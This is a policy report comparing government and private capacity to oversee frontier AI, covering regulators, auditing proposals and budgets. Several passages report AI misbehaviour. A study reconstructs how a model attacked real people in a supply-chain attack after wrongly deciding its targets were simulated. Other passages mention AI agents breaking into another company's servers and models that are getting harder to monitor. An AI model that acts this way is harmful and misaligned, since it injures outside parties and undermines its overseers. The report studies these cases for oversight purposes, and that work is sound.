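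A British law might not have prevented this loss of access. Such a law could make a company submit a model before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States, so the government had no British sale to block. Britain recovered its access through diplomacy, and a long record of useful testing presumably helped.

The institute's reliance on companies' consent also limits what it learns. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. The institute, however, says its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps companies explain their methods in general terms and keep the details secret. Either way, the institute mostly has to judge a finished model by its behavior.

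It also keeps much of what it learns private, sharing some research only with certain government agencies and companies. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on September 7 that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### A study of the institute's own accident

The institute created one of its evaluations in response to the accident in its own hacking tests in July 2026, when models acted against real people. Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on targets that had nothing to do with the test. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victims rely on, such as shared software.

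In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why. They built simulated copies of the original test and ran Mythos 5 and models from other companies in them. They then compared what each model did, the reasoning it wrote while doing it, and its answers to direct questions about whom it was allowed to attack.

Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people in the test. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The other models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

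The people in these copies really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct. Any such experiment has this weakness, because nobody can ethically repeat the test on real victims. But in July the same kind of reasoning led Mythos 5 to attack people who were not simulated. A model that reaches a convenient conclusion by bad reasoning will sometimes be wrong, and this one could often give the right answer when asked directly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model concludes that it is in a simulation.

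This sort of study needs people who can rebuild a complicated test and read a model's reasoning closely enough to spot an invalid step. The institute's staff have also checked work done elsewhere. A 2026 study by the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI had independently estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

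### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

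These duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. If it suspects that a company has understated a model's hacking ability, it can demand documents and answers under Article 91 of the act. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and require the company to provide access. Under Article 93, it can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

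It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

The EU has since amended the AI Act without changing these powers. A package called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The dates come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still being negotiated, noted that the delay would not affect Articles 91 to 93.

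Draft rules from October 2026 would help the EU's AI Office, which has few investigators, by giving it more time to fine companies. The office normally has five years to fine a company, but under the draft any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients. The questions covered security, safety and copyright, and providers of the most advanced models received extra ones.

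After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because the EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Neither the act nor a British law would have given regulators much power over a model that Anthropic offered only to Americans.

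By late November the Commission had begun a second round of questions. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes these requests and an open letter urging the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

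### Whether the office has enough technical staff

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 people in six teams. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. If more than 30 companies answered the August requests, the compliance team had about one person per company.

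Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament in June that most of the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But the unit also covers biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, where a cybersecurity background is less useful. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, advised the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biology just because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

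Outside experts fill some of the gaps. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who could disclose information that no evaluation would reveal. The office still needs full-time staff who can run a long series of tests on a new model.

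The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if everyone in the safety and compliance teams already does this work, the new posts would bring the total to only 110.

The shortage most affects the office's ability to check what companies tell it. The open letter, which Pour Demain helped organize, notes that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a company used or whether it ran an evaluation properly. The current staff can probably ask good questions and examine one or two models in depth, but they could not do that for every company that received a request.

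The AI Office also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office's first large fine would very likely be against an American company, so a decision that should be based on technical evidence could become part of a trade dispute.

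### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover how the company uses outside assessors and how it decides whether to release a model, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

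The law sets no standard for the plans. According to a California Assembly analysis, a developer must describe whether and how it manages the risks, so it could comply by honestly describing a weak plan.

Companies report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also prepares the state for earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements (McGuireWoods (2025)).

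Cal OES may not learn much from the reports. A company has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, add "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and state whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under the wording in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), theft of a model or loss of control over it generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. If a model breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody, the break-in may therefore go unreported, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

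Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement goes further than anything in the federal framework, and it covers a risk that the NSA's review just before release can miss. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which the public can also submit, but mentions no specialist staff or budget for reading these submissions.

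The public can't yet tell how many reports Cal OES has received. The office will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027, and it must restrict the internal-use reports to staff who need to see them. This restriction protects companies' secrets but makes it hard for outside experts to make up for any expertise the office lacks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and after later amendments its duties start on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the duties have not begun, the law has not yet produced any filings or enforcement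 actions.

The department is a promising choice because it already supervises banks and insurers, and its examiners are used to checking what companies tell them. They will still need colleagues who understand AI models.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but a bill in Congress would override some of them. If it passed without creating equivalent federal duties, the government would lose information that no federal body can currently demand.

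### Skilled staff and legal powers

The events of April 2026 support the idea that skill can matter more than legal power. Britain's testers had Mythos Preview almost immediately, while news outlets were still reporting in June that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU's AI Office, because its powers did not start until August. It is not yet known what happens when the office orders a company to hand over a model.

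The EU has some skilled staff as well as legal powers. Its safety and compliance teams have 72 people, while the American center's 2026 appropriation would pay for at most about 28. The EU office is still short of staff because its duties are so large. Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff, who can spend their time on research and testing because they do not have to prepare legal cases against companies with far more lawyers.

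California's law gives the state more information than the federal government can demand, but no right to test a model, and the state has no evident team of specialists to question what companies report. The arrangement costs little and may still deter a company from hiding a serious accident, because a false statement can lead to a penalty and employees who report an accident have legal protection.

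The leading AI developers are American, and in the September dispute at least one of them withheld a model from an ally at the White House's informal request. More staff or stronger laws would not remove this limit on British and EU oversight. The US federal government does not face it, because Congress could require American developers to submit their models for testing wherever they planned to sell them, and even if they planned to use them only internally.

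## Relying on industry's experts: aircraft certification and private AI auditors

Even if Congress required developers to submit their models, the government has few people who can test them. One answer is delegation, in which a regulated company's own staff or a private body carries out checks on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long certified aircraft this way. The system's worst failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

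### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has to approve a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer writes plans for proving that each part of the design meets the rules. The FAA keeps some of these plans to review itself and hands the rest to authorized engineers who work for the manufacturer. The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one. In 2005 it created a system that let the manufacturer choose and manage them, while the FAA supervised their unit as a whole. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

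This division of work makes sense if the FAA itself reviews the features that are new or dangerous, but it relies largely on the manufacturer to learn which features those are.

On the MAX, the FAA failed to recognize the danger of flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The plane's engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. MCAS pushed it back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots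 lost control.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report on the 737 MAX, several of the Boeing engineers authorized to act for the FAA knew about the result and did not tell the agency.

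Delegation explains only part of the failure. FAA officials themselves decided how much training pilots needed, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. An agency that did every review itself could still approve a dangerous plane if the manufacturer misled it, although better-informed engineers would be harder to mislead.

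### Expertise, pressure and the 2020 law

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also questioned whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. Delegation may have contributed to any shortage, because engineers who rarely do difficult reviews get little practice at them.

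The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its authorized engineers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of them said they had felt such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers still nominate their authorized engineers, but the FAA must now approve each one and give them advisers at the agency they can contact directly. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about software that can act without a pilot's command. The law also forbids managers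 from interfering with authorized engineers and protects whistleblowers.

These changes address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly, but they have not fully solved the problem of independence. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against authorized engineers, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

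### The FAA's defense of delegation

The FAA argued that it had no realistic alternative. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The agency could also point to a long safety record. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and an engine failure that killed one person in April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on any of the main US airlines. A committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the MAX crashes found the certification system effective overall, and doubted that the FAA would have produced a safer plane by doing the work itself.

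Aviation's safety record is good evidence for delegating routine checks, such as whether a seat meets a known strength requirement, but weaker evidence for relying on a manufacturer to identify what is new and dangerous in its own design. Aviation also has detailed rules that engineers have refined over decades, and independent investigators who examine every serious crash. Frontier AI has neither, so delegating as much to AI companies would be riskier.

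### Drug companies pay for the regulator's own reviewers

Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, but scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than company employees, examine the data and decide whether to approve the drug. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have also paid fees that help fund these reviewers. For fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines that it negotiates with the industry every five years.

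GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) attributed the improvement to the larger staff and found that the source of the money had no special effect. Congress could presumably have achieved the same result by paying for the reviewers itself.

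The evidence on undue influence is mixed. GAO found that companies had withdrawn a slightly higher share of drugs for safety reasons since the fees began, but the size of the difference depended on which years it compared. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18% of FDA reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. The survey could not establish how much of this pressure came from the fees.

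*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were about five times as high, though withdrawals are rare and the estimate was very uncertain. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a later study by Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern. Time pressure might lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous drug even if the reviewer doesn't favor the company.

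Even with these problems, the FDA's arrangement is safer than the FAA's in that its reviewers do not depend on the applicant for their jobs and the agency keeps the expertise that the fees pay for. A similar fee could support federal AI testers, but Congress would have to impose it, and a 30-day review of a frontier model would give the testers even less time to pursue doubts than drug reviewers have.

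### Three proposals for AI

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing center already does some of this work, but the main proposals would give much of it to private bodies:

| | Licensed verifiers (SB 813) | Industry self-regulator (Hassabis) | Evaluation clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) |
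|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The AI company that wants a certificate | The leading AI companies | AI companies that opt in, through fees |
| Who picks the auditor | The AI company | Nobody, since the body does the testing itself | The clearinghouse |
| Who checks the auditor | The state attorney general, in the original bill | The Securities and Exchange Commission, in a version the White House considered | The clearinghouse, which is a federal body |
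| What government must know | Enough to set safety goals and reject a weak verifier | Enough to recognize lenient standards and tests | Enough to accredit auditors and inspect their work |

### Licensed private verifiers

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given a developer a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that its model caused. The bill stalled in committee that year, but its supporters still promote the idea.

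Fathom, a group that advocates for this model, outlines it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, licensed experts compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them, and companies opt in for legal clarity and a trusted mark. The appeal is that the government would not have to keep up with every testing method, and the verifiers could hire people whom agencies cannot afford.

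Competition is also the main weakness. If a developer can choose among several verifiers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The state's power to revoke licenses would discourage the worst verifiers only if the attorney general's office could tell a weak test from a good one. Wrongly certifying a model would create a false sense of safety and make it harder for people harmed by the model to win compensation.

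Setting outcomes is hard for the government. A state could require that a model give novices no significant help in making a virus, but even the 2025 laboratory trial with novices could not establish whether the models it tested met that standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, raises a related objection to most discussion of auditing. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed rules, but an AI verifier would often have to invent the rules and would have a commercial reason to invent ones its customers could meet.

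### A self-regulator like the stockbrokers'

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single national body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had briefed the administration and other AI companies beforehand and hoped to have the body working by the end of the year.

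Developers would submit frontier models to the body at least 30 days before release. The body would decide which models count as frontier and test their safety and security, working with government laboratories on national security risks. Its board would include independent experts and people from open-source AI. Submission would be voluntary at first, but could become compulsory for models distributed in the United States once the tests proved effective. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

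The proposal won broad support in the industry. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the SEC. A private body could pay far more than federal agencies can, and it would not need an annual appropriation. AI companies also could not shop for a lenient verifier, because there would be only one.

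FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from such criticism, but it is still surprising that FINRA restricted no brokerages.

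Stockbroking also has thousands of firms, while frontier AI has only a handful, so one large developer could threaten to leave a voluntary body and take much of its budget with it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

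The SEC would be an odd supervisor. It understands self-regulatory bodies, but it would need AI engineers to judge whether a test of a model's hacking or biological ability was sound. Without them, it would be in much the same position as the FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit. The self-regulatory body would also have no power over a model that a foreign government built for its own military, since the developer would not need access to the American market.

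### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes to keep private auditors but stop companies from choosing them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign each company an auditor. Auditors would not have to please the companies they audit to get more work.

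An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Factories there normally hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a different system at randomly chosen factories. Auditors in the trial were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other teams repeated some of their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

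The repeated measurements were an important part of that experiment, and they would be the hardest part to copy. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the smoke from a chimney a second time, but repeating an audit of a frontier model takes another team with the same access and skill, and such teams are scarce. In a 2024 accountability report, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, called for more investment in training people to evaluate AI. The clearinghouse's fees would help new firms enter the market but would not produce experienced auditors immediately.

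Tech Policy Press published a similar plan in which an independent nonprofit, rather than the government, would run a fund for assessors and decide who qualifies. That would make political interference less likely, but the fund would have no authority over a company that refused to cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists wants direct government oversight, although it warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. Its clearinghouse would also be open to political pressure, since a White House that disliked an audit could try to influence who received the next one. Random assignment, with a public record of every choice, would make this harder.

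Like the other two proposals, the clearinghouse would be voluntary at first. A company with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to join.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Some outside evaluation already takes place without a license, a self-regulator or a clearinghouse. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developer did not intend. Three researchers at METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20.

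METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made some changes after Anthropic commented, but these did not affect the conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance is temporary because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

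The review also benefited from METR's access. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government official who read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favorably.

Anthropic began giving METR much more access five days before the review came out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment from Anthropic and space in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. These are good criteria, but Anthropic chose both the criteria and the evaluator, and it could end the arrangement.

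The first results, on the use of AI to speed up AI research, appeared on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

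METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, but the redactions make it much harder for anyone else to check its judgment. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence lets outsiders tell a competent, tough evaluator from a friendly one. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic is some evidence of its independence, but another evaluator might use the same secrecy to hide a careless investigation.

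Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies to competitors, not to the government. Anthropic could show federal testers the full evidence under a confidentiality agreement, and they could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the government would need people who can interpret it independently.

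## Proposals to enlarge federal capacity

Private auditors help only if someone in government can judge their work, and for AI the federal testing center would probably do that. Congress could give the center a larger budget, a permanent basis in law, or both. Other proposals would bring in private donations or create a separate laboratory that can pay more than the civil service.

### What a fully equipped center would cost

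IFP built its estimate from the cost of one technical employee. It multiplied the top GS-15 salary in Washington for 2025 by 1.8, roughly the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST:

$195,200 × 1.8 ≈ $351,000 a year

IFP then estimated how many people the center would need for its tasks under the AI Action Plan. In the table, the first four amounts are IFP's, and the rest follow from the ratios and percentages it published:

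| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Subtotal | $52.0 million |
| Support staff (one for every 6 to 10 technical staff) | $5.2–8.7 million |
| Other overhead (10%) | $5.7–6.1 million |
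| Contracts and grants (10% of everything above) | $6.3–6.7 million |
| Computing (8% of the same base) | $5.0–5.3 million |
| Total | $74–79 million |

IFP's own total is "up to $84M". The difference may come from leadership and other staff not counted in the simple ratio. The $52 million subtotal would pay for about 148 people at $351,000 each.

The $26 million version would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and hold two meetings a year with outside groups. It could offer little guidance to intelligence agencies on what to look for in foreign AI projects, and little help in setting up a center where banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks.

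IFP's least realistic assumption seems to be about pay. It applies one salary to everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Paying 20 senior researchers $400,000 each instead of $195,200 would add only about $4 million. The larger obstacle is that NIST cannot currently pay anyone that much by law.

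The 1.8 multiplier may be too high. It reflects laboratories full of scientific instruments, while the center mostly runs software. IFP also adds another 10% for overhead.

IFP also expects that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so their builders could move to other work. That is doubtful for tests of ability. The leading models already score nearly the same on CAISI's school mathematics test, for example. The center would have to keep replacing such tests, which would make the $24.6 million an ongoing cost.

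IFP's budget includes only $5 million to $6 million for computing. The Federation of American Scientists also thinks that evaluating existing models takes millions of dollars a year in computing, far less than training new ones. But Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that tests that spend little on computing can underestimate what a model can do. If computing took up 30% of the center's budget instead of 8%, IFP's total would rise to about $100 million. Donated computing, such as Anthropic promised in June, could fill part of the gap but would make the center somewhat less independent.

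The 2026 biology laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. Two such trials a year would take more than half of the roughly $7 million available for contracts, unless the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security paid for them.

IFP's figure of $84 million looks realistic because Britain's institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, costs about $88 million a year. However, IFP consulted that institute's staffing levels, so the similar cost does not independently confirm the figure. The figure is still reasonable for planning and is more likely to be too low than too high.

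### Money for fiscal year 2027

The administration asked Congress for about as much as IFP's minimal version would cost. IFP puts the request at $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million, with the same base and a $17 million expansion. Gates and Szakal run NIST's budget and planning offices and give their figures to a tenth of a million dollars, so rounding doesn't explain the difference and their number is probably the better one.

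The center would grow while the rest of NIST shrank. NIST's laboratory programs received $843.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $729.2 million, and the House bill would provide $725.4 million, 14% less than in 2026. Gates and Szakal list no separate House amount for the center.

In 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, including "up to" $10 million for the center, according to instructions quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The center was therefore not guaranteed any of the money. In April, 26 organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to increase both figures, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

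By December 8, 2026, Congress had not passed a final appropriation for the Commerce Department. The package before the House that day would keep the department on stopgap funding until March 19, which would normally limit the center to at most $10 million a year. The loan that topped up the center's 2026 budget has also ended, so unless the center saved some of that money, it now has about a third less to spend than it did last year.

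The administration could move some money without waiting for Congress. IFP says about 70% of the account that funds NIST's laboratories is flexible. Raising the center's funding from $28 million to $84 million would take $56 million, or about 8% of what the House would give the laboratory programs. NIST also has to write the new standards for screening synthetic DNA, so moving the money could strengthen AI oversight but weaken biosecurity. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, which would suit buying computers better than paying permanent staff.

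### The House bill to establish the center

No law requires the center to exist, so a commerce secretary can rename it or rewrite its mandate by announcement. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would require the Commerce Department to have such a center for five years after the bill becomes law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the center evaluate American and foreign models, support voluntary standards, and compare progress in the United States with progress in rival countries. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, based on their characteristics and abilities, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. The committee's markup record shows that it added work on standards for AI agents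 and work on AI systems that do AI research.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The amount is below the administration's request, and Obernolte calls it "insufficient" in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needs.

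Obernolte repeated his estimate of about $100 million at a hearing in July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse a figure, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte's estimate is rough, but it is close to IFP's total with a more generous allowance for computing.

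The bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. That is well above what NIST can pay now but below what many new PhDs earn at AI companies. Obernolte also proposed and then withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15.

The center's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A seat in that process might not have helped in June 2026, because Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without an interagency review. But the director could have sent the council an assessment of Amazon's finding without waiting to be asked.

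The bill does much less to protect the center's independence. The commerce secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term. The center's publications would follow NIST's usual review procedures where practicable, which offers some protection against political editing. But the director "may" publish evaluations and is not required to, so the bill would not have prevented the reported halt to publication in 2026.

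Developers would still decide whether to share unreleased models, and the bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power. It also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gave the center to regulate the company's related activities. This restriction could matter more than the director's lack of power. It would encourage companies to be candid, but an official who learned of a serious danger from a company's documents might be unable to use them to justify an order. The text does not make clear whether the restriction covers the center's test results on a model that the company supplied. Congress could add an exception for imminent danger and still keep most of the incentive for candor.

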